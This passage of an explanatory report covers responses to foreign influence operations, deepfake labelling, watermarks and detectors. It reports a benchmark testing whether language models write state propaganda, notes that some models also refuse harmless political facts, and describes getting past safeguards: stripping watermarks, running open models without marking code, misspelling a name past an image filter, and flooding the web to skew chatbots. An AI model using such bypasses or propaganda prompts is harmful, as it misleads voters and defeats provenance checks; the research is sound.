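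Election results can't show whether an operation persuaded voters either. A candidate whom Russia attacked could win by less than she otherwise would have, or lose because of the economy. The accusation against Talarico appeared a day after early voting opened in Texas, but comparing early ballots with later ones wouldn't isolate its effect, because people who vote early differ from those who wait and both candidates kept campaigning throughout.

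A better test would repeat the 2016 method with voters who had answered questions before September and agreed to share what appeared in their feeds. Researchers would then need X's help to tell which recorded views came from people rather than bots. Outsiders can see that a post accusing Talarico had 1.3 million views, but until X releases more data, they can't tell how many came from people who could vote in Texas.

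## Disrupting an influence operation and warning the public

The fake video accusing James Talarico drew more than 850,000 views in its first day before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The operators lost one disposable account. Those responding to influence operations usually have to act without knowing how many people believe the fake. Each response deprives the operator of something different.

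| Response | Who can do it | What the operator loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove a network of accounts | The platform | Accounts, followers and posting history |
| Ban the operator from an AI model | The company that runs the model | Access, until it opens another account or changes model |
| Seize web domains | Police and courts | Web addresses and the links that lead to them |
| Impose sanctions or bring charges | Governments | Banking, travel and foreign partners |
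| Expose the operation | Anyone with good evidence | Secrecy |
| Prepare the audience | Governments, platforms, schools and news outlets | Some of its power to persuade |

### Removing accounts

In August 2023 Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 pages that it linked to Chinese law enforcement. The pages had about 560,000 followers, but the operators had probably bought many of the pages from spammers, along with their fake followers. Meta traced the operation, which researchers call Spamouflage, to more than 50 platforms and forums. The operation was still posting about American politics a year later.

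New fake accounts are cheap. In December 2025 a University of Cambridge team reported that verifying one with an American phone number cost about 26 cents on average. At that price, the operators of the 200,000 accounts that X attributed to China could verify the same number of new ones for about $52,000. An account whose operator has spent two years using it to make friends is much harder to replace. Removing accounts should therefore do more damage to an operation built on believable personas than to one like Matryoshka, which posts from batches of throwaway accounts.

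The best evidence that removals can work comes from a domestic case, Twitter's suspension of about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, found that less misinformation circulated afterwards, including among people who had followed the suspended users. But those users had real audiences, and closing an operation's accounts protects few voters if most of its viewers are bots.

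### Banning operators from AI models

AI companies can sometimes catch propaganda before anyone posts it, because they can see what an operator asks their models to write. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts belonging to five covert operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. None had got past Category Two on the breakout scale. The bans may have stopped these operations early, but most operations fail anyway, so the low scores don't show that the bans worked.

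A banned operator can switch to another company's model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), by Quelle, Bright and colleagues, tests how many models would help. Their system collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. It picks out claims that would do serious harm if many people believed them, and samples 50. The researchers ask 17 models to write social media content supporting each claim, using four prompts that range from a bare request to one that casts the model as a news influencer. They count a model as complying if its answer repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse.

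To find out whether a model was recognising propaganda or just avoiding politics, they also tried 50 harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-documented claims critical of China. The table shows how often five of the models complied for each set.

| Model (developer) | State propaganda | Harmless facts | Facts critical of China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9% | 70% | 55% |
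| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Claude Haiku had the best score against propaganda, partly because it responded cautiously to political posts in general. Kimi K3 refused to help with most of the propaganda, but it refused true statements about China just as often. The three Ministral models made the claims worse in more than 60% of their answers. One of them added a new accusation about turning deadly pathogens into weapons.

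The bare request worked better than the more elaborate prompts, so an operator doesn't need a cover story. It also needs only one model that complies. The Ministral models are small and free to download, so an operator can run them on its own computers, where no company can ban the operator.

Quelle and colleagues measured the models' willingness to help, not the effect on readers. They tested only in English and gave the models no web search, so the models couldn't look up new claims. The sample also included claims that an automated fact-checker had rated unverifiable. Some of those may be true, so a model that refused all of them would sometimes refuse an honest activist.

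### Seizing domains and blocking outlets

In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 web domains from Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that published fake articles on copies of real news sites. One copy of the *Washington Post* used the address washingtonpost.pm. A new domain costs perhaps $10, so the operators could replace all 32 for a few hundred dollars. DFRLab found Doppelganger websites still running a month later. The affidavit supporting the seizure probably hurt the campaign more than the seizure did, because it made public internal planning documents that researchers could use to recognise the campaign's later work.

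Governments can also block outlets. The European Union banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in March 2022, days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024) compared Twitter users in countries with and without the ban. Pro-Russian slant fell among users who had previously interacted with the two outlets, but returned to its earlier level within about two weeks. Other pro-Russian accounts seem to have filled the gap by posting more, a displacement similar to that seen with the sexual deepfake forums.

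### Sanctions and criminal charges

Sanctions freeze a person's or company's assets and make it illegal to do business with them. The EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency, the contractor behind Doppelganger, in July 2023, and the United States followed in March 2024. The campaign continued, but prosecutors used the sanctions as part of their legal case for seizing its domains. In December 2025 the EU sanctioned John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow, over work connected to Storm-1516. Storm-1516 still attacked a French presidential hopeful the following summer and Talarico in October.

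Criminal charges have a similar weakness when the defendants are in Russia. In 2018, Special Counsel Robert Mueller charged 13 Russians and three companies over the Internet Research Agency's work, and none of the 13 has stood trial. One of the companies sent lawyers to court, where it could demand to see the prosecution's evidence without anyone risking prison. The Justice Department dropped the charges against it in 2020.

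Charges work better against an operation that depends on people the courts can reach. In September 2024 prosecutors accused two RT employees of secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that paid popular right-wing commentators for videos. The two Russians remained free, but YouTube removed the company's channel and the company closed within days. The operators lost access to an audience that the commentators had spent years building, a much bigger loss than 32 domains.

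### Deciding whether to warn

Exposing an operation also repeats its story, but staying silent leaves people who have already seen the fake without a correction. Which does more harm depends largely on how widely the story has already spread.

Suppose a share *r* of a million voters has seen a fake, and 10% of those believe it. A warning would reach half of all the voters. It would halve belief among the people who had seen the fake, but leave 0.2% of the others believing a story they would never otherwise have heard. Then

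believers removed = 1,000,000 × *r* × 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 25,000*r*

believers created = 1,000,000 × (1 − *r*) × 0.5 × 0.002 = 1,000(1 − *r*)

If 2% of voters have seen the fake, the warning corrects 500 people and misleads 980. If 20% have seen it, the warning corrects 5,000 and misleads 800. The two effects balance when just under 4% have seen it. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores people who would have seen the fake later. Those people are a reason to act sooner when the fake is spreading fast.

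Correcting a false claim may carry little risk of misleading people who had never heard it. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) reports three experiments with 1,718 people. A week after reading a correction of a false claim that was new to them, participants were generally no more likely to believe the claim than people who had read nothing about it. A clear correction is therefore fairly safe, though a headline that repeats the claim and leaves the correction to the fourth paragraph may not be.

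Officials can warn the public about a fake before anyone has attributed it. When a video of torn-up ballots in Bucks County appeared in October 2024, the county's election board could tell from its own stationery that the envelopes and other materials were fake, and said so the same day. Federal agencies blamed Russia a day later. Just Security's *What Just Happened* credits the openness of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the intelligence office that tracked such campaigns, with helping people debunk the video quickly.

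#### When a warning looks partisan

An official who says Russia is attacking one candidate appears to be helping that candidate. President Obama's officials worried about this in 2016 and didn't publicly accuse Russia of the email thefts until 7 October, a month before the vote. The *Washington Post* published a recording of Donald Trump boasting about groping women the same afternoon, and the accusation got little attention.

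When Democrats Mark Warner and Jim Himes described their classified briefing in October 2026, the White House and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US spy agencies, did not immediately comment, according to KSL's *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*.

### Canada's threshold

To keep politicians out of the decision, Canada's Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, created in 2019, has five senior civil servants decide whether to tell the public about an incident during an election campaign. They are the head of the civil service, the prime minister's national security adviser and the top officials for justice, public safety and foreign affairs. They must tell the public if they agree that an incident, or several together, threatens the country's ability to hold a free and fair election. They consider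 how badly an incident could damage the vote or its credibility, and how confident they are in the intelligence.

Ministers can't veto the announcement. The panel tells the prime minister, the other party leaders and the election authority, then the public. It is harder to accuse the panel of inventing a standard to suit one side because the rule exists before anyone knows which party will be attacked.

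The panel made no such announcement in the 2019, 2021 or 2025 elections. Critics think the threshold is too high, particularly for attacks on a single district. In 2021, false stories on the Chinese app WeChat targeted Kenny Chiu, a Conservative member of parliament who had proposed a register of foreign agents. Chiu lost his seat. The panel knew about the stories but didn't think they endangered the national election, and voters in his district got no official warning.

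By 2025 Canada had a partial solution. During the election campaign, a government task force held weekly press briefings where it could describe incidents below the threshold. On 7 April, three weeks before the vote, it said that a WeChat account linked to the Chinese Communist Party was posting about Mark Carney, the prime minister. It named the account and estimated that the most popular posts had one to three million views. When briefings are regular, officials can disclose something minor without seeming to declare an emergency. Nobody has measured whether the briefing changed what voters believed.

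### Chatbots and data voids

Staying silent about a rumour has become riskier because people now ask chatbots about it. When reliable sources have published little or nothing on a subject, a gap known as a data void, search tools return whatever there is. The morning after the Talarico video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked chatbots whether anyone had accused him of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim. So did AI Overview, the summary at the top of Google's search results, although the pages it cited didn't mention the claim.

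Just "yes" would have been a literally true answer to that question, since the man in the video had accused him. But a useful answer also needed to include the fact that the supposed witness was an impostor, and little evidence of that had been published yet.

Chatbots do much better with older stories. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, run with NewsGuard, of six chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. Each chatbot was asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left them unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. AI summaries in search engines did worse than the chatbots, and Microsoft Bing's failed more often than not.

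NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of every story in that test, and some of the stories were seven months old. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot will say on a story's first morning, which is when the Talarico video was spreading fastest.

#### Whether Russia is "grooming" the models

Some researchers suspect that Russia floods the web with articles so that AI models will absorb them. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

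Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. They put 13 questions to four chatbots from Manchester and Bern, repeating each one to allow for random variation. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 cited a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim or calling it unverified. All 34 were answers to narrow questions about details mainstream outlets hadn't covered. If grooming had worked, the sites should also have appeared in answers to broader questions.

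Data voids explain those results better than grooming does, but a test of 13 questions can't rule grooming out. An operator who understands data voids can also create one by inventing a story so specific that nobody else has written about it. The accusation against Talarico created such a void, whether or not Storm-1516 had chatbots in mind.

Either way, somebody has to publish a reliable account quickly, in text that search tools can find. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that fact-checks can greatly improve models' answers once the fact-checks are in the training data. A chatbot with web access can use a new article much sooner. AI companies could also make their products warn users when a claim is only hours old and has few sources. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that users usually get a better answer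 by asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again.

### Preparing people in advance

"Prebunking" means warning people about a falsehood or a manipulative technique before they meet it. In February 2022, for example, the US government announced that Russia was planning to film a staged Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invasion. Russia did not use such a video as its justification for the war, but it may have changed its plans for reasons other than the announcement.

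Experiments give clearer evidence, and the effects are modest. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made short videos about manipulation techniques such as scapegoating and emotional language (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). They showed two of the videos as adverts to American YouTube users, then asked some of the viewers, and similar people who hadn't seen them, to identify the technique in a sample headline. Across 22,632 responses, viewers answered correctly about 5 percentage points more often than non-viewers. Each view cost about five cents, so getting one more person to answer correctly cost roughly a dollar.

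The test came within a day of the advert. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly such effects fade, using five experiments with 11,759 people. Written and video lessons could still help after a month, but the effect of a game faded faster. A short reminder restored some of the benefit, mainly by helping people remember the lesson. A campaign before a November election would therefore work best if it started in October or repeated its lessons.

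Some of the apparent benefit may be general suspicion, which would suit a state that wants people to distrust everything. Suppose a voter rejects 60% of false headlines before a lesson and 70% afterwards. If she also goes from rejecting 20% of true headlines to rejecting 30%, she has become more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on prebunking games and found this pattern. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found that fact-checks and media literacy lessons could also reduce belief in true information.

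Warnings about a specific claim avoid some of this problem because they tell people what is true as well as what to doubt. *Prebunking Elections Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) tested short AI-written articles about common American election myths on 4,293 registered voters. The articles reduced belief in the myths for at least a week. But this method depends on knowing which myths are coming, as an election office might with rumours about voting machines. It could hardly have predicted the rumour about Talarico.

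### Romania cancels an election

When a campaign succeeds before anyone responds, the remaining options are much worse. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate few had expected to do well, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. He had become popular on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified intelligence documents, and on 6 December, two days before the run-off, the court annulled the whole election. Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the run-off.

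The documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became active shortly before the vote, and $381,000 in payments from one user to people promoting Georgescu. They compared the methods to those used in Russian operations elsewhere but contained no proof that Russia was in charge. The news site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The party denied intending to help him.

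The best argument for annulment concerns campaign finance, and it holds whether or not Russia was involved. A candidate who declares no spending while others pay influencers to promote him may have broken the law, and honest rivals can't undo that advantage after he takes office. A run-off held under those conditions could have given him the presidency for five years.

But the court had little evidence that the campaign changed the result. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate. If the voters the campaign won over would otherwise have stayed at home, it would have had to supply about one in six of his votes to get him into the run-off. That is possible, but none of the published documents showed it. The court still discarded more than nine million votes. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises European governments, warned in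 January 2025 that courts shouldn't annul elections on classified intelligence alone.

Annulment also lets a foreign government succeed without getting its candidate elected, if a few hundred thousand dollars and a suspicious-looking network are enough to cancel the vote. Romania barred Georgescu and held the election again in May 2025, when Nicușor Dan, a pro-European centrist, beat the nationalist George Simion by 54% to 46%. That result doesn't vindicate the court, because it can't show what voters would have done in December. An annulment should require published evidence of illegal conduct large enough to have plausibly changed who won, and Romania's court didn't provide it.

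### Who is responsible in Europe

The European Commission opened a case against TikTok on 17 December 2024 over its handling of the Romanian vote. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year whether their services create "systemic risks", including to elections and public debate. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

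The duty covers how the service is designed and run, so a platform doesn't break the law every time a false post stays up. That protects free speech better than an order to delete falsehoods would. But cases are slow, as those against X have been, and can't help during a six-week campaign.

Other bodies work faster. The EU's diplomatic service tracks foreign campaigns and runs an alert system for governments to share what they find. In November 2025 the Commission announced a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to bring national efforts together. National governments still decide what to tell their own voters, and some have agencies for this work, such as France's VIGINUM and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. A small country without such an agency depends on its neighbours, researchers and the platforms.

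### Who is responsible in the United States

The US government has dismantled much of its system for countering foreign influence operations since the start of 2025. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force by memo, according to a *Washington Post* report carried by the *Daily Herald*. The task force had investigated foreign campaigns and shared information with platforms and state officials. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) reports that the State Department closed its Global Engagement Center and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lost about a third of its workforce. According to ProPublica, all CISA employees who specialised in elections were eventually fired or moved.

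In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center and moved its work to other offices. By law, the center can't formally close until 2028. The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* reports that two officials now jointly coordinate the spy agencies' election work, and that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) promised to keep the existing procedure for notifying people about foreign interference. The National Security Agency has also named an election lead, KEYT reports.

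Intelligence agencies could therefore still find a foreign campaign in 2026, but had fewer ways to warn election officials. CNN described the channels for passing on threat information as the weakest since 2016, according to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). In 2024, CISA ran an election-day war room with state and local officials and updated reporters every few hours. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the agency would be largely absent this time. However, Warner and Himes said their access to intelligence was better under Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*.

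The administration says these units had strayed from their purpose. A Department of Homeland Security spokesperson accused CISA of "electioneering instead of defending America's critical infrastructure", and Gabbard said the Foreign Malign Influence Center had politicised intelligence. Many Republicans believe that government contacts with platforms suppressed conservatives' speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs in a lawsuit about such contacts had no standing, so it did not decide whether the contacts were lawful.

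Just Security replies that the center did not recommend censorship and also publicised Iran's efforts against Trump. The free speech complaint is much stronger against private requests to delete posts than against public warnings, which anyone can read and dispute. The government could have stopped the requests and kept the warnings.

It is hard to tell how much the cuts mattered in the midterms. Researchers outside government attributed the Talarico video within about a day, so voters did get a warning. But those researchers can't intercept messages, and they don't have phone numbers for thousands of local election offices. A county clerk can still announce that a video of torn-up ballots is fake, as Bucks County did, but she may have nobody to ask whether the neighbouring county received the same video.

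## What labels, detectors and content bans do for each problem

Policymakers usually propose labels, detectors and content bans for deepfakes as a whole. A county clerk who doubts a video can check the file for a mark left by an AI program, run it through a detector, or find out whether the law forbids the video. A pupil whose classmates are sharing a nude fake of her can try the same things. But labels and detectors mostly help show whether AI made the picture, which matters far more to the clerk than to the pupil, who already knows.

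### How marks get into a file

Some provenance data is metadata, a record stored with the picture. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, AI companies and platforms. A camera or AI tool that follows the standard records when and how it made the picture, computes a cryptographic hash of the file, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature. If somebody changes the picture without adding a new signed entry, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

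A watermark is part of the picture itself. Google's SynthID changes pixels by amounts too small to see, and Google says a matching program can find the pattern later, even after someone resizes the image or alters its colours. Massin (2026), who handles Google's relations with EU institutions, lists Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among its partners. Ofcom notes that some watermarks also record who made a file, when, and with which tool.

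Text can carry a watermark too. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed a secret rule that sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words afresh before each word the model writes. The model leans towards green. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a human writer who doesn't know the rule will use about 50% green words. For a text of *T* words, *G* of them green, the test score is

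*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) ÷ √(*T*/4)

A 200-word text with 140 green words scores 5.7, a score that fewer than one in ten million texts would reach by chance. A 20-word post with the same share of green words scores only 1.8, and about 6% of human-written posts of that length would score at least as high. The method would therefore work much better on a long article from a fake news site than on a single post on X, although an investigator could pool several posts from one account.

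### How marks get lost

A screenshot doesn't keep the original file's metadata, and platforms also tend to discard metadata when someone uploads a picture. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* posted an AI-generated video with C2PA provenance metadata on eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, in a description they had to open. That month the publication *Indicator* reported a larger test, in which platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of 516 AI-made posts. Both tests predate the EU's labelling duties.

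Watermarks are harder to lose by accident, though Ofcom warns that repeated editing and compression can weaken them. An attacker can also remove one on purpose by adding enough random noise to hide the pattern, then having another AI model redraw the picture without the noise. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025; not the study of the same name about DC Weekly) cites research suggesting that every existing watermark is easy to remove.

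A hostile state can avoid watermarks by downloading an open model, deleting the code that applies them and running the model on its own computers. It can also deceive people without AI. Storm-1516 hired an actor to accuse Tim Walz, and Matryoshka put false captions on genuine footage of film stars. The operators of nudification apps have no reason to watermark their pictures either.

Marks can also mislead. Someone could copy an AI watermark onto a genuine recording to make it look fake. Ofcom warns that if people come to expect provenance data, they may doubt real footage that lacks it, which would increase the liar's dividend.

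### What a mark is worth to a victim

Ofcom thinks labels and watermarks are less likely to help against deepfakes that demean than against those that defraud or disinform, because a sexual image may do the same harm even after it is proved fake. But proof can still protect the victim from some of the consequences. A woman at risk of so-called honour-based violence may need to convince her relatives quickly, and a teacher may need to convince an employer. The original clothed photo, if the woman can find it, might convince her relatives better than any watermark, because they can understand it without an expert.

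A mark could also help police find the offender. If it shows which company's tool made the picture, they can ask that company for the account records. Daepp and colleagues add that removing a watermark may be evidence of an intent to deceive. But a mark that names only the tool doesn't identify the user, and many free tools ask for no identification. Indian fact-checkers told the researchers that people made fewer voice clones with ElevenLabs, an AI speech company, after it introduced a fee of $1 a month. The fee was trivial, but it tied each user to a payment account. The researchers caution that governments could use the same records to suppress speech, so access to them needs legal limits.

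Signed metadata may be most useful against propaganda when it is attached to genuine recordings. Several journalists in the same study wanted a fast way to verify when and where someone had filmed an event. A newsroom can use the metadata to show where its footage came from, whether or not hostile governments label their fakes, and a politician will find that footage harder to dismiss.

### The EU's labelling duties

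Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must mark AI-generated output in a way that software can read. Deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes. They must do the same for AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. According to Mondaq, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough for evidently satirical, artistic or fictional works.

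These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. The fine for failing to do so can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. It includes an optional EU icon for deepfakes. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), providers that follow the code should generally use several layers of marking, so that a picture that loses its metadata may keep its watermark. The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which makes Grok, is not on the list, but the legal duty applies to companies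 whether or not they sign.

The visible-label requirement does little about the usual maker of an intimate deepfake. The European Commission says that people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media are outside the Act, unless they do it for economic benefit. In its draft guidelines in May, the Commission had interpreted this exception more narrowly. Conventus Law describes an example from the draft in which someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise the mayor's policies could not rely on the exception. The draft also said that platforms which only distribute such material aren't deployers.

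A contractor in Moscow, by contrast, is legally obliged to label its fakes, because it uses AI professionally and the Act covers foreign companies whose output people use in the EU. But it won't label them, and a European regulator can hardly collect a fine from it.

For intimate deepfakes, the EU has a new ban on nudification tools, with fines more than twice as high as those for missing marks. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), companies may not supply a system made to generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They also may not supply a general image tool that lacks reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. Even if labelled, such an image is lawful only with the explicit consent of the person shown.

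### Whether labels change belief or sharing

Labels can't do much if people never see them. In Ofcom research reported by IBC, a broadcasting trade site, 85% of adults supported AI labels on online platforms, but only 34% had ever seen one.

Labels have some effect on whether people who see them believe a factual claim. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. Labeling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. An AI label therefore somewhat reduces trust in truthful publishers as well as in propagandists.

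Labels that discredit a fake image may not make an argument less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average. Telling readers that an AI had written the message did not significantly change this effect, although nearly all of them believed the label. A fabricated photo of a riot loses its value as evidence once the reader knows AI made it, but an argument about taxes can be just as good or bad whoever wrote it.

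A deepfake video can keep some of its influence even after viewers are warned that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants a deepfake of someone apparently confessing to a crime or other misconduct. Many still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who accepted a specific warning that the video was fake. The three experiments had only 175, 275 and 223 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the results suggest that a label may not clear the name of the person depicted.

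Labelling only some AI-made posts may also make the rest look more trustworthy than they would with no labels at all. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that putting warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

None of these experiments tested sexual images. The closest evidence is the 2021 study, whose respondents judged sexual deepfakes highly harmful even when labelled. There is little reason to expect an EU icon to change that.

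### How well people and detectors do outside the laboratory

People are poor at detecting deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, with a margin of error that included the 50% expected from guessing. In an online quiz that Microsoft researchers described in 2025, about 12,500 people judged real and AI-generated images and got 62% right. They knew that some of the images were fake and were trying to score well, unlike someone scrolling past a clip.

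Automated detectors do better, but not as well as advertised. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested them on material that circulated online in 2024, collected from social media and users of a detection service. Open-source detectors that had done well on older test sets did far worse on this one. The best commercial products correctly classified roughly 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio recordings, less than the researchers expected from a human forensic analyst.

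Those scores are two years old, and both generators and detectors have improved since, so they shouldn't be read as today's accuracy. But the reasons for the drop remain. Circulating files are often cropped, compressed copies, and Ofcom cites tests by the human rights group Witness in which such changes often led to wrong results. New generators also leave different traces, and a forensic expert told Ofcom that a detection technique usually lasts two to five years before it needs replacing.

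A detector can also be very accurate on one company's output and miss most of another's. OpenAI said in 2024 that its detector identified 98% of images from its DALL-E 3 model and wrongly flagged 0.5% of images that AI hadn't made. But it flagged only 5% to 10% of images from other companies' models, so a propagandist could mostly avoid it by switching generators.

### False alarms when fakes are rare

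Suppose a detector catches 98% of fakes and wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine pictures. If a platform runs it on a million uploaded pictures, 1,000 of them fake, it catches 980 of the fakes. It also flags 4,995 of the 999,000 genuine pictures, so only about one in six flagged pictures is fake.

In general, if *p* is the share of items that are fake, *s* the share of fakes the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine items it wrongly flags, then

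share of flagged items that are fake = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table applies this to a platform's feed and to a fact-checker's desk, where half of 100 suspicious clips are fake. The weaker detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine items. The two settings and this detector's figures are invented.

| Setting | Detector | Fakes caught | False alarms | Share of flagged items that are fake |
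| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feed of 1,000,000 items, 1,000 fake | Strong | 980 | 4,995 | 16% |
| Feed of 1,000,000 items, 1,000 fake | Weaker | 800 | 99,900 | 0.8% |
| 100 suspicious clips, 50 fake | Strong | 49 | Fewer than 1 | 99% |
| 100 suspicious clips, 50 fake | Weaker | 40 | 5 | 89% |

Even the weaker detector is useful to someone who already has reason to suspect a fake, as Lead Stories did with the videos accusing James Talarico. But if a platform ran the same detector on its feed and removed everything it flagged, most of the pictures deleted would be genuine, including some that are evidence of real events.

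Even with a perfect detector, the platform would have to judge which AI-made pictures misrepresent someone, because many are jokes, adverts or retouched holiday photos. Ofcom notes that this judgement often requires a person.

For the victim of an intimate deepfake, the worrying error is a detector's failure to flag the fake. If 100 victims submitted fakes to the weaker detector, 20 would get no confirmation, and a suspicious husband might treat that as proof that the picture was real. Anyone who offers a victim such a test should explain beforehand that a negative result is not proof. Platforms shouldn't need the test, since they have to remove real intimate images too.

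Detection helps victims more when it happens earlier, inside the AI tool. A company can scan the prompt and the finished image and block nudity before the user sees it. Ofcom considers this well suited to sexual deepfakes. It works less well for political deepfakes, because a filter can't easily tell a satirist's picture of a president from a propagandist's. Filters aren't reliable for sexual images either. Users of Microsoft's image generator got round its block on Taylor Swift by misspelling her name, and anyone who runs an open model can remove the filter.

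### Banning the content in the United States

In the United States, a ban on a type of picture must comply with the First Amendment. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored to that interest, and could not be replaced by a less restrictive measure. False speech does not automatically lose First Amendment protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a plurality of the justices suggested that a public database of the real recipients could protect the medals' honour instead.

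#### Intimate images

Three of the state rulings that upheld intimate-image laws show how such a ban can survive.

Courts in Vermont and Minnesota applied strict scrutiny to their states' laws against sharing intimate images without consent, and upheld them. In *State v. VanBuren* (2018), Rebekah VanBuren had got into a man's Facebook account and posted nude pictures that another woman had sent him. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Michael Casillas had used a former girlfriend's passwords to obtain a sexual video of her, which then went to 44 people. The Illinois Supreme Court used a more lenient test in *People v. Austin* (2019), which concerned a woman who had sent her former fiancé's relatives nude pictures of his lover. The court treated Illinois's law as a privacy rule, comparable to those that protect medical records.

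The courts' reasoning overlapped. The pictures concerned private matters, so restricting them did very little harm to public debate, while the harm to the people shown was severe. The laws also covered only pictures of identifiable people who hadn't consented, with exceptions for matters such as reporting crimes. It is hard to think of a less restrictive measure that would work, since a victim can't counter a naked picture of herself by making a statement.

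All three cases involved real images, and the privacy argument fits deepfakes less well because a fake made from a woman's public profile photo doesn't reveal anything she had kept private. Even with real images, the Vermont court later let the charge against VanBuren fail because prosecutors hadn't shown that the woman could reasonably expect the man to keep her pictures private.

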